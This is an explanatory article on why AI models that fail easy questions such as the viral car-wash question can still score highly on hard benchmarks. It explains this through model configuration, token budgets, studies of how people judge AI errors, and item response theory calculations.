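# Why AI models that fail simple tasks can still be advancing: item response theory, uneven abilities and the reporting of capability

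## What users see and what testers measure

An AI model's capability is the range of tasks it can complete and how hard those tasks can get before it fails. Developers, government institutes and university groups measure capability with tests. Most other people judge it from the answers they get. In 2026 these two kinds of evidence often supported opposite conclusions. Testers reported that some models could break into computer networks without help, while people shared screenshots of chatbots getting everyday questions wrong. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities from test answers, has dealt for decades with test-takers who pass hard questions and miss easy ones, and many of its methods also apply to AI.

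GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a result of each kind. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, the model broke into the hardest simulated company network that AISI had built. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that it did so in all 12 of its runs. A week earlier, Google DeepMind had published a test made up of very easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, arranged 544 of these questions in families of four close variants and checked whether models got them right every time. The best model, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, fell short of full consistency on about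 8% of the families.

### The testers' vocabulary

A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. The large language models behind today's chatbots take in text, and often images or sound, and write their answers one token at a time. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and an item is one question or task in it. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers can compute it across many items or across many attempts at one item. Repeated attempts at one item matter more for AI than for people because a model's output contains some randomness, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

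An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result, and chooses the next command until it finishes or uses up its token budget. Everything the agent writes to itself along the way counts against that budget.

Two kinds of test are common in cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag task, the test-taker has to defeat some piece of security, for example by cracking a cipher or exploiting a faulty website, to reach a hidden string of characters called the flag. Producing the flag solves the task, so a computer can do the scoring. A cyber range is a larger test that simulates a network of computers, so testers can run a whole attack, with many steps that depend on one another, without harming anyone.

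An easy failure, at the other end of the scale, is a wrong result from an AI model on a task that most adults do without effort.

### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, posted on X about a growing gap in how people understood AI capability. He described one group that had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and judged AI by that experience. They laughed at its made-up facts and at viral videos of its spoken version, Advanced Voice Mode, mishandling a question about whether to drive or walk to a car wash. The other group paid for the newest models and used them at work in programming, mathematics and research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, used in the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, as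 examples of these models. This group had watched a model restructure an entire code base in an hour, or find and exploit security holes. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other, and that both were describing something real.

Karpathy's post gives two explanations. The first is that the people who laugh have mostly used old or free products. If that is the reason, the best current model should answer the same question correctly. The second is that progress varies by subject. Even a customer paying $200 a month, Karpathy wrote, will notice less progress in search, writing or advice than in technical work, where a computer can check the answers during training and where the companies earn more. If that is the reason, a better subscription will help only a little.

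Karpathy was relying on what he saw in his own feed, not a survey, but others noticed a similar split. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* sorted social media responses to the car-wash question into two camps, one of which consisted of sceptics who took the wrong answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all.

For the voice mode, some evidence supports the explanation by system. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted in the same month that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. That suggested a model from the era of GPT-4o, about two years old by then. Models often get such details about themselves wrong, so this is weak evidence, but it fits how the product behaved. Willison also explained that the case misleads people because it feels natural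 to assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one available, and they have no easy way to find out otherwise.

### The car-wash question, model by model

The car-wash question began as a post on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and must choose whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

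Within days, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one connection. Each model got the question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 models chose correctly. Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 were right on some runs. Results differed widely even between models from the same company.

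| Company | Model | Right answers in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| xAI | Grok-4-1 Reasoning | 8 |
| xAI | Grok-4-1, non-reasoning | 0 |

A screenshot of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" failing the question is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows which version was used. But the table also shows that switching to a newer model does not always help. GPT-5.2 did worse than the earlier GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, beat the later and much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Performance on this question does not closely track a model's general strength.

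Ten runs are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that answers correctly all ten times could still have a true success rate of around 70%, by the usual 95% margin. Opper also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for supplying models with better context, the remedy that Wunderlich recommends. The survey company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the rest may have tapped a button without reading, but a question that more than a quarter of respondents get wrong is only just an easy one. GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of its ten runs, which is about as well as the public did.

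A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that growing food causes pollution. In all ten reruns it gave the same argument but answered "walk". Li and colleagues tested for this problem systematically in seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model favoured walking. Six models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to have the car there moved the switching point, but distance still decided the answer. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but it only weakly favoured walking even when the errand was a coffee 10 metres away.

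In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B was right one time in ten. The two teams worded the question slightly differently and extracted the answer in different ways. Wunderlich let the models write out their reasoning, while Li and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers directly after the question. So the result depends on more than the model and its version.

### One name, many configurations

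A configuration is the system that somebody tests or uses. It includes the model version, its reasoning effort (how much it writes to itself before answering), its tools, its token budget and its safeguards (measures that block dangerous requests). Almost none of this is clear from a company or product name. Two people who say they asked ChatGPT may have used models released two years apart, one with web search and a minute of reasoning and the other with neither.

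The standing instructions around a user's question are also part of the configuration, and they can change the results greatly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six sets of instructions, 20 times each. With no instructions, the model was never right. Telling it what role to play changed nothing. Adding facts about the user, such as where the car was parked, brought the success rate to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding brought it to 85%, and all the layers together brought it to 100%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same four-step instruction alone, but only 0% to 30% of the time when that instruction was placed inside the long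 instructions of a commercial product. Within each comparison, the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, stayed the same.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give a test-taker's chance of success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties, such as its difficulty. In IRT, each configuration of an AI model counts as a separate test-taker with its own ability. When a configuration fails an item, its estimated ability falls. The failure is evidence about a stronger configuration only to the extent that the two tend to miss the same items, which has to be measured.

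GPT-6.2 Astra's two results came from different setups. AISI tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off, working as an agent for hours at a stretch. Kelly and colleagues asked single questions and deliberately excluded outside tools. Strictly speaking, the two scores belong to two different test-takers with the same name. AISI notes that its figures do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in the public product, so someone who doubts that the chatbot on their phone could break into a company network may well be right.

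### How much a token budget can change

The token budget is the part of the configuration that users are least likely to think about, but it matters a great deal in cyber work. The safety research firm Lyptus Research measured attacking skill on 291 tasks, with ten professional security experts taking part, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It reported the results as time horizons, which testers find by estimating how long each task takes a human expert, plotting a model's success rate against that time, and reading off the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, here 50%. With a budget of two million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the same model had a time horizon of 10.5 hours without any retraining.

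*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, describes the larger-budget run as a rerun of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, which complicates the comparison. Rerunning only failures saves money, and a model that solved a task with two million tokens would probably solve it with ten million. But a rerun also gives the model a second attempt. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, it succeeds half of the time with one attempt and three quarters of the time with a second attempt after each failure, even if the extra tokens don't help. Part of the rise to 10.5 hours may therefore come from luck on the second attempt, and the two published figures are not enough to determine how much.

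The AI Security Institute's experience suggests that a model's measured performance depends heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. The institute caps runs on its set of narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, it reports, the newest models succeed so often that it can no longer calculate a time horizon, because the longest task in the set is 12 hours. In some other tests the institute has allowed 100 million tokens, according to Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026), which adds that not every company or attacker could afford that much. An everyday chat reply uses a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A person typing into a chat window and a tester running an agent overnight can therefore see very different performance from the same weights.

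The software around the model, or harness, can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testing organisation's standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Which score is more relevant depends on the purpose. The higher score is more useful to a buyer who will run the model in OpenAI's harness. A researcher comparing models from several companies needs scores from the standard harness, so that every model is tested under the same conditions.

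### Easy failures in the newest models

Configuration is a good explanation for the voice-mode videos and for many of the screenshots. But it can also be used to excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always say that another version, with more tokens or better instructions, would have got it right. If nobody checks that claim, no failure will ever count as evidence against a model. Testers can check it by putting the same question to the stronger configuration several times.

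When researchers do so, a good share of the failures remain. Li and colleagues built 100 everyday scenarios, each with a hidden condition, and tested ten models in the versions available in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all of the conditions. GPT-5.4, a strong model by the standards of that spring, did well on most of them but chose correctly in only 47% of samples on the car-wash kind, where some object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive 46% of the time on average.

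*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise among numbers, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight scored below 30%. The results show that strong models still have this weakness, but not how often it causes failures in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model failed and rewrote those it passed. When they removed the misleading framing and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it.

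Some models also still get the original question wrong. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 voted to walk and 12 to drive. In another of these polls, Claude Opus 4.7, successor to a model with a perfect score in February, voted "walk" but then wrote an explanation that concluded it was necessary to drive, according to Opper's published record.

By December 2026 most of these models were no longer the newest, but GPT-6.2 Astra was, as OpenAI had released it that month. Astra missed easy questions in DeepMind's test, and people who use it for serious work have reported problems too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who follows every major release, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback that Mowshowitz gathered was negative, and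 an outdated model cannot explain it because these users had the new one.

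## The argument from an easy failure to low ability

People who doubt the reports of rapid progress can point to an easy failure by even the best system available and reason as follows.

1. Tasks can be put in order of difficulty.
2. Anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones.
3. This model failed an easy task.
4. So it cannot do the hard ones, and a benchmark that reports otherwise must be faulty.

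Few people spell the argument out like this, but something close to it lies behind the joke that a chatbot which tells its user to walk to the car wash is hardly a threat to a bank. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept that the model cannot do the hard tasks. Anyone convinced that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, and that it also misses easy questions, therefore has to reject at least one of the three.

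Each premise has a weak point. Premise 1 assumes a single order of difficulty, but the order most people have in mind comes from their experience of other people, and different tasks may be hard for a model. Premise 2 assumes that a test-taker either can or cannot do a task. In item response theory, the chance of success rises with ability, so even a very able test-taker can miss an easy item now and then. Premise 2 also assumes that all tasks draw on one ability. If noticing an unstated condition and finding a software flaw draw on different abilities, a model can be strong in one and weak in the other. In Premise 3, "this model" may cover many configurations, and one wrong answer cannot distinguish a model that always fails a question from one that fails it one time in ten.

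### Why the reasoning works for people

If premise 2 holds exactly for a test, psychometricians call the test a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Anyone who passes an item on such a test also passes every easier item. The table shows how six imaginary test-takers answered four questions, with the easiest on the left.

| Test-taker | 7 + 5 | 38 + 47 | 23 × 17 | Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | Score |
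|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 4 |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | 3 |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| D | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| F | wrong | right | right | right | 3 |

Four questions allow 16 patterns of right and wrong answers, but a Guttman scale allows only the five patterns of A to E. On such a scale, you can tell from the score which questions someone got right, because anyone who scores 3 must have got the first three right. F also scores 3, but with a pattern the scale doesn't allow. The doubter is in effect claiming that nobody like F exists.

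F is rare among people. Real tests don't fit the pattern perfectly, because people guess and make mistakes, but hard skills usually build on easier ones. Nobody learns to solve quadratic equations before learning to add, and solving them involves addition. People also learn in roughly the same order, so a question that is easy for one adult tends to be easy for others.

Human test scores also correlate positively across domains. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Researchers have since found the same tendency in many kinds of test, and psychometricians summarise it with a general factor. An employer who sees an applicant struggle with a simple written exercise therefore learns something about how the applicant would handle numbers, but only a little, because the correlations are far from perfect.

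A teacher marking F's paper would suspect that F had slipped on the first question or copied the answer to the last. The doubter reasons the same way about AI when claiming that the benchmark must be faulty. Copying does have a real counterpart in AI, since a model's training data may have included the test questions and their answers.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use what they call the Ability Model, based on item response theory, to describe how people judge one another. The model replaces the Guttman scale's strict rule with probabilities. Suppose an employer thinks an applicant is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong applicants get a certain easy question right 98% of the time, and weak ones 70%. After a wrong answer, the odds are 15 to 1 that the applicant is weak (30% against 2%). If the question is a hard one that strong applicants get right 60% of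 the time and weak ones 10%, the odds after a wrong answer are only a little more than 2 to 1 (90% against 40%). It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, provided that strong applicants almost always get the easy question right.

That condition can fail even among people. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who makes basic grammar mistakes in a second language. A native speaker may take them as a sign of poor education, because they would be one in another native speaker. But the native speaker is wrongly applying their own idea of what is basic. The car-wash question raises the same problem for AI, because some strong models failed it as consistently as weak ones did.

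### How people generalise from a model's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people assume that questions harder for humans are also harder for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to paid online participants and to ChatGPT 3.5, and defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and the average person 67%. But ChatGPT missed roughly one question in five whether the question was easy or hard for people, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

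The researchers then paid participants to estimate the chance that a test-taker had got a question right. Of these participants, 222 made estimates for a randomly chosen person and 911 for ChatGPT. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, although its actual success rate was nearly the same across questions. The participants had assumed that questions harder for people were also harder for ChatGPT, but their estimates for other people fell about twice as steeply.

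Next, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of correctly answering one of the hardest questions, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised the estimate. A failure on an easy question lowered the estimate more than a failure on a hard one. The fitted relationship implies that the drop was about five percentage points larger for the easy set of questions than for the hard set. So people do draw the doubter's inference, but in this experiment an easy failure had only a modest extra effect.

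An error can reduce trust more when it looks absurd. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some wrong answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and child-rearing. The answers came in pairs that other parents had rated as equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install it is useless but understandable, while an answer about baby food is bizarre. Trust fell 75% further among parents who saw the less understandable errors. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a set of parenting articles, 39% of these parents chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable errors. Yet most of Dewey's answers were highly useful. "Walk to the car wash" is a bizarre error, which may be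 why it spread so widely.

These experiments each cover one subject or one product, whereas the doubter generalises from an everyday errand to computer security. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise across subjects. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimates. The researchers therefore used most of the survey to test pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, and trained a program on the responses to predict when such changes occur.

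For random pairs of questions, the program predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also reproduced premise 2 in one example, predicting that seeing a model get a basic question about colour right would hardly affect what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong would make them more doubtful. These figures are predictions rather than a count of responses, though the training data showed the same tendency.

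If people seldom generalise between unrelated questions, those who doubt a cyber benchmark because of a car-wash failure probably see the two as related, because they take the car-wash question as a test of common sense and assume that all difficult work requires common sense. That assumption is stronger than premise 2. Failing an easy task does rule out a hard task that contains it as a step, as long multiplication contains addition, at least when no tool can supply the missing step. But someone has to show that the hard task contains the easy one. An attack on a network does require keeping track of unstated conditions, such as which account has access to which machine, but overlooking the car in the car-wash question doesn't show that a model will overlook those conditions too.

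### Reactions to errors in general

Part of the reaction to an AI failure may be unrelated to how easy the task was. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could stake a bonus on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. In one, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The model's forecasts were off by about four ranks on average and the participants' by about eight.

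According to *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the study's data, 302 of the 528 people who had not seen the model's earlier forecasts (57%) bet on it, compared with 217 of the 508 who had (43%). Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly change people's choices. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this study as a repeat of a smaller one, to check that the first result was not due to chance. The study used simple statistical models, however, and people might react differently to a chatbot.

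Later work suggests that aversion to AI is weaker and less uniform than the 2015 result implies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, with large differences between contexts. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) reviewed more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people preferred AI to humans when they thought it was more capable at the task and the task did not call for a personal approach. Both reviews are about attitudes to AI in general, and most of the research they cover did not show people a specific failure.

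The most direct test of whether people make the doubter's inference about a generative system found little sign that they do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Each group saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids differed by only about one cent between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams and those who saw them on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

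Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to put people off the tool more than hard errors. They suggest that people can tolerate a strange pattern of errors if the pattern is clear, just as they trust a calculator that cannot hold a conversation. The design may also have hidden part of the effect. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex, so a participant who had learned that the tool fails on simple ones could bid less on those and more on the others, leaving the average unchanged. Easy errors did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than hard errors did, and among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy errors led to clearly lower bids than five hard ones. This last result came from an exploratory analysis and needs its own test, but if it holds up, easy failures will most mislead the people who know least about AI.

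Together, the experiments support the limited conclusion that many people infer low ability from an easy or absurd failure, though how strongly depends on the setting. Whether the inference is correct depends on the model. It was wrong for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, because human difficulty did not predict the model's errors. Dreyfuss and Raux do not extend that finding to every later model, and the inference would be a good one for a model whose errors did follow the human order of difficulty.

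### Overrating a model after a hard success

Premise 2 can also make people too optimistic. If anyone who can do a hard task can do the easier ones, then a model that finds security holes can be trusted with a simple errand. An enthusiast who reasons this way shares the doubter's premise but starts from the model's success at a hard task instead of its failure at an easy one.

In the experiment with mathematics questions, this upward inference was stronger than the downward one. A success on a hard question raised people's estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, while the effects of easy and hard failures differed by five points. The comparison is not quite fair, because people were always predicting the answer to a hard question, and a success on another hard question may have seemed more relevant. A hard success could also move people's estimates closer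 to the truth, because they had started out too pessimistic about ChatGPT on hard questions.

A follow-up experiment shows more clearly how this inference can lead to bad decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux chose one set of questions on which people did better than the AI (78% right against 66%) and another on which the AI did much better (66% against 23%). Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The best policy was to use the AI only for the questions that are hard for people. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with a chatbot with a name and a human manner gave it all the questions, including the easy ones. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15% did. The percentages are rough, with just under 60 people in each group, but they suggest that a human manner encourages people to judge a machine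 by human standards.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar risk with stronger models. They used a program to predict people's expectations of eight language models, then scored how well those expectations matched the models' actual answers. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best match, at 0.569. For a user who insisted on being 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, at 0.392. That last gap is small, and the models are now old. The mechanism is that a capable model gives many impressive answers, which make people confident about questions it then gets wrong. In one case, people saw Llama-2 work out an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

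People do not always give credit for impressive performance. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that had to spot people near railway tracks. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed someone, even if the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more if a human would have spotted the person easily. Yet it was rated no higher for detecting fifteen people than for detecting one. The results probably differ from those of the mathematics experiments because a safety system is supposed to miss nobody, so raters have little reason to give it extra credit for detecting more people.

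### From the failure to the benchmark

The last step of the doubter's argument, that the benchmark must be faulty, assumes that a sound benchmark would match a user's experience. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows how the two could differ even when neither is wrong. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pillars are the questions it can answer reliably. Suppose half of the spans between pillars are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long, weak spans, so the average span the walker experiences is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Doubling the number of pillars cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. A model can therefore improve everywhere and still surprise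 its users with failures.

This is theory, without measurements of real users, and it depends on the benchmark counting every gap once, however wide. A benchmark that drew questions in the proportions users ask them would not have this bias. Public impressions have a further bias that the bridge leaves out, because people share screenshots of ridiculous answers more widely than screenshots of correct ones.

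People can also doubt a benchmark without relying on easy failures. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos, which it had not released to the public, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies' claims, argued in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was probably less alarming than the reports suggested. He also thought it was probably not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across the full range of intellectual work. But he called that question a red herring, because "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm". He pointed out that ChatGPT cannot reliably run a timer, yet people have linked it to delusions and suicides. In his view, Mythos might do great damage even if it made things up and was unreliable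 outside areas such as programming and mathematics.

Marcus thus rejects the idea that a model must be harmless because it fails an easy task, but he still has doubts about how the company tested its model. He quotes a friend in cybersecurity who asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much human researchers had contributed, and who objected that outsiders could not try the model themselves. The answers to those questions could show that the company's report was exaggerated, but they don't depend on whether ChatGPT can run a timer.

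## What one failure shows in item response theory

Item response theory gives the probability that an able test-taker will miss an easy item. We can use that probability to calculate how much one easy failure should count against an AI model, and whether success on a hard task offsets it. The result depends heavily on whether very able test-takers sometimes miss easy items for reasons that have little to do with ability.

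### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version of the theory is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance P of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 98.2% at four. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, meaning right answers per wrong one, by e.

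The scale has no natural zero, so testers usually place zero at the average test-taker. Difficulties then mostly fall between −3 and +3, according to a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025). *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) defines ability narrowly, as performance within one benchmark domain under one testing procedure, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

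*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applies an extended Rasch model to 17 language models that graded students' short answers to science questions. Each student's answer was an item, and it counted as difficult if the models tended to grade it wrongly. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by difficulty. On a set of answers about basic electricity, a model called OpenChat-3.5 graded 67.2% correctly in the second-hardest group and 12.9% in the hardest. Some decline was inevitable because the difficulties came from the same models' mistakes, but how steeply accuracy fell varied a lot between models with similar overall scores.

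### One easy failure and one hard success

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model has an ability of 1 or 3. The user has seen it fail an easy item with a difficulty of −3 and pass a hard one with a difficulty of 7. No school test would include an item at 7, but a benchmark built to defeat human experts might. The Rasch formula gives these chances:

| Result | Weaker model (θ = 1) | Stronger model (θ = 3) |
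|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy item (b = −3) | 1.80% | 0.25% |
| Passes the hard item (b = 7) | 0.25% | 1.80% |

Statisticians weigh a result by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The 15 to 1 against the job applicant who missed an easy question was one such ratio. The easy failure is about 7.3 times as probable for the weaker model as for the stronger one, and the hard success is more probable for the stronger model by the same factor. The two results cancel, so a user who thought both abilities equally likely beforehand should still think so.

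The cancellation follows from the Rasch model, in which the estimate of ability depends only on how many items the test-taker got right, not on which ones. The user would be just as undecided about an AI model that passed the easy item and failed the hard one.

One failure on an easy item is evidence of low ability, strong enough to cancel out a success on a far harder item but not to outweigh it. If the model passes a second hard item, the evidence again favours the higher ability by 7.3 to 1, and nothing in the calculation suggests that the hard test was faulty.

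### Items that tell models apart, and items that don't

Rasch's formula assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by adding a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A high discrimination makes the chance of success rise steeply when a model's ability is near the item's difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. By the formula, a model with ability half a unit below that item's difficulty would pass 23% of the time, and a model half a unit above it 77%. With a discrimination of 1, the same two models would pass 38% and 62% of the time.

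Discrimination also determines how much a failure counts. If the easy item in the example had a discrimination of 2, failing it would favour the weaker model by 55 to 1. At 0.5, the ratio would be only 2.5 to 1, and a success on a hard item with the usual discrimination of 1 would outweigh it. At zero, all models would have the same chance of passing, so a failure would provide no evidence about ability.

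The car-wash question seems to have had low discrimination among the models of early 2026, because some strong models in Wunderlich's test failed it as often as weak ones. Testers estimate an item's discrimination from the answers of many test-takers, and they can't infer it from how absurd a wrong answer is.

In the two-parameter model, an AI model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of answering each item correctly, however steep or flat the items' curves are. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) identifies this as a limitation, because real AI models also differ in which items they do relatively well on. It adds a term for how well a particular AI model and item match. Another remedy is to use a statistical model that gives each AI model several abilities.

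### Successes by guessing

On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who knows nothing has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The three-parameter model includes this as a guessing floor, c, below which the chance of success never falls. The question's difficulty is then the ability level at which the chance of success is halfway between the floor and 100%, or 62.5% for four options.

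A guessing floor makes success on a hard item weaker evidence of ability. If the hard item in the example offered four options, the weaker model would pass it 25.2% of the time and the stronger one 26.3%. The success would favour the stronger model by only 1.05 to 1, and the failure on the easy item would far outweigh it.

Blind guessing is hopeless in a capture-the-flag task, but there could still be a floor if the solution leaked into the training data or the agent found a shortcut that the task's designers overlooked. People who distrust a cyber benchmark are in effect claiming that its hard items have such a floor. Even a floor of 2% would cut the weight of the success on the hard item from 7.3:1 to 1.7:1.

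### Failures by lapse

The four-parameter model adds an upper limit, u, for the opposite case. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) explains it as an allowance for lapses such as inattention or slipping. A language model has its own sources of lapses, including the randomness in its output and a scoring program that misreads a correct answer. The full formula is:

P = c + (u − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

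With an upper limit of 0.98 and no guessing, even unlimited ability gives only a 98% chance of success, and the remaining 2% is the lapse rate. In the example, the weaker model now fails the easy item 3.8% of the time and the stronger one 2.2%. About nine in ten of the stronger model's failures are lapses, so the easy failure favours the weaker model by only 1.7 to 1. The hard success favours the stronger model as much as before, because the upper limit lowers both models' chances of passing by the same proportion. Together, the two results favour the stronger model by about 4.3 to 1.

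| Assumption | Easy failure favours the weaker model by | Hard success favours the stronger model by | Both results together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lapses or guessing | 7.3 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 | Even |
| 2% lapse rate | 1.7 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 for the stronger |
| 2% lapse rate and 2% guessing floor | 1.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | Even |
| No lapses, four answer options | 7.3 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 7 to 1 for the weaker |

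The two percent lapse rate has such a large effect because the stronger model would otherwise fail the easy item only about once in 400 tries. With lapses, it fails about once in 45 tries, so a failure is far less surprising.

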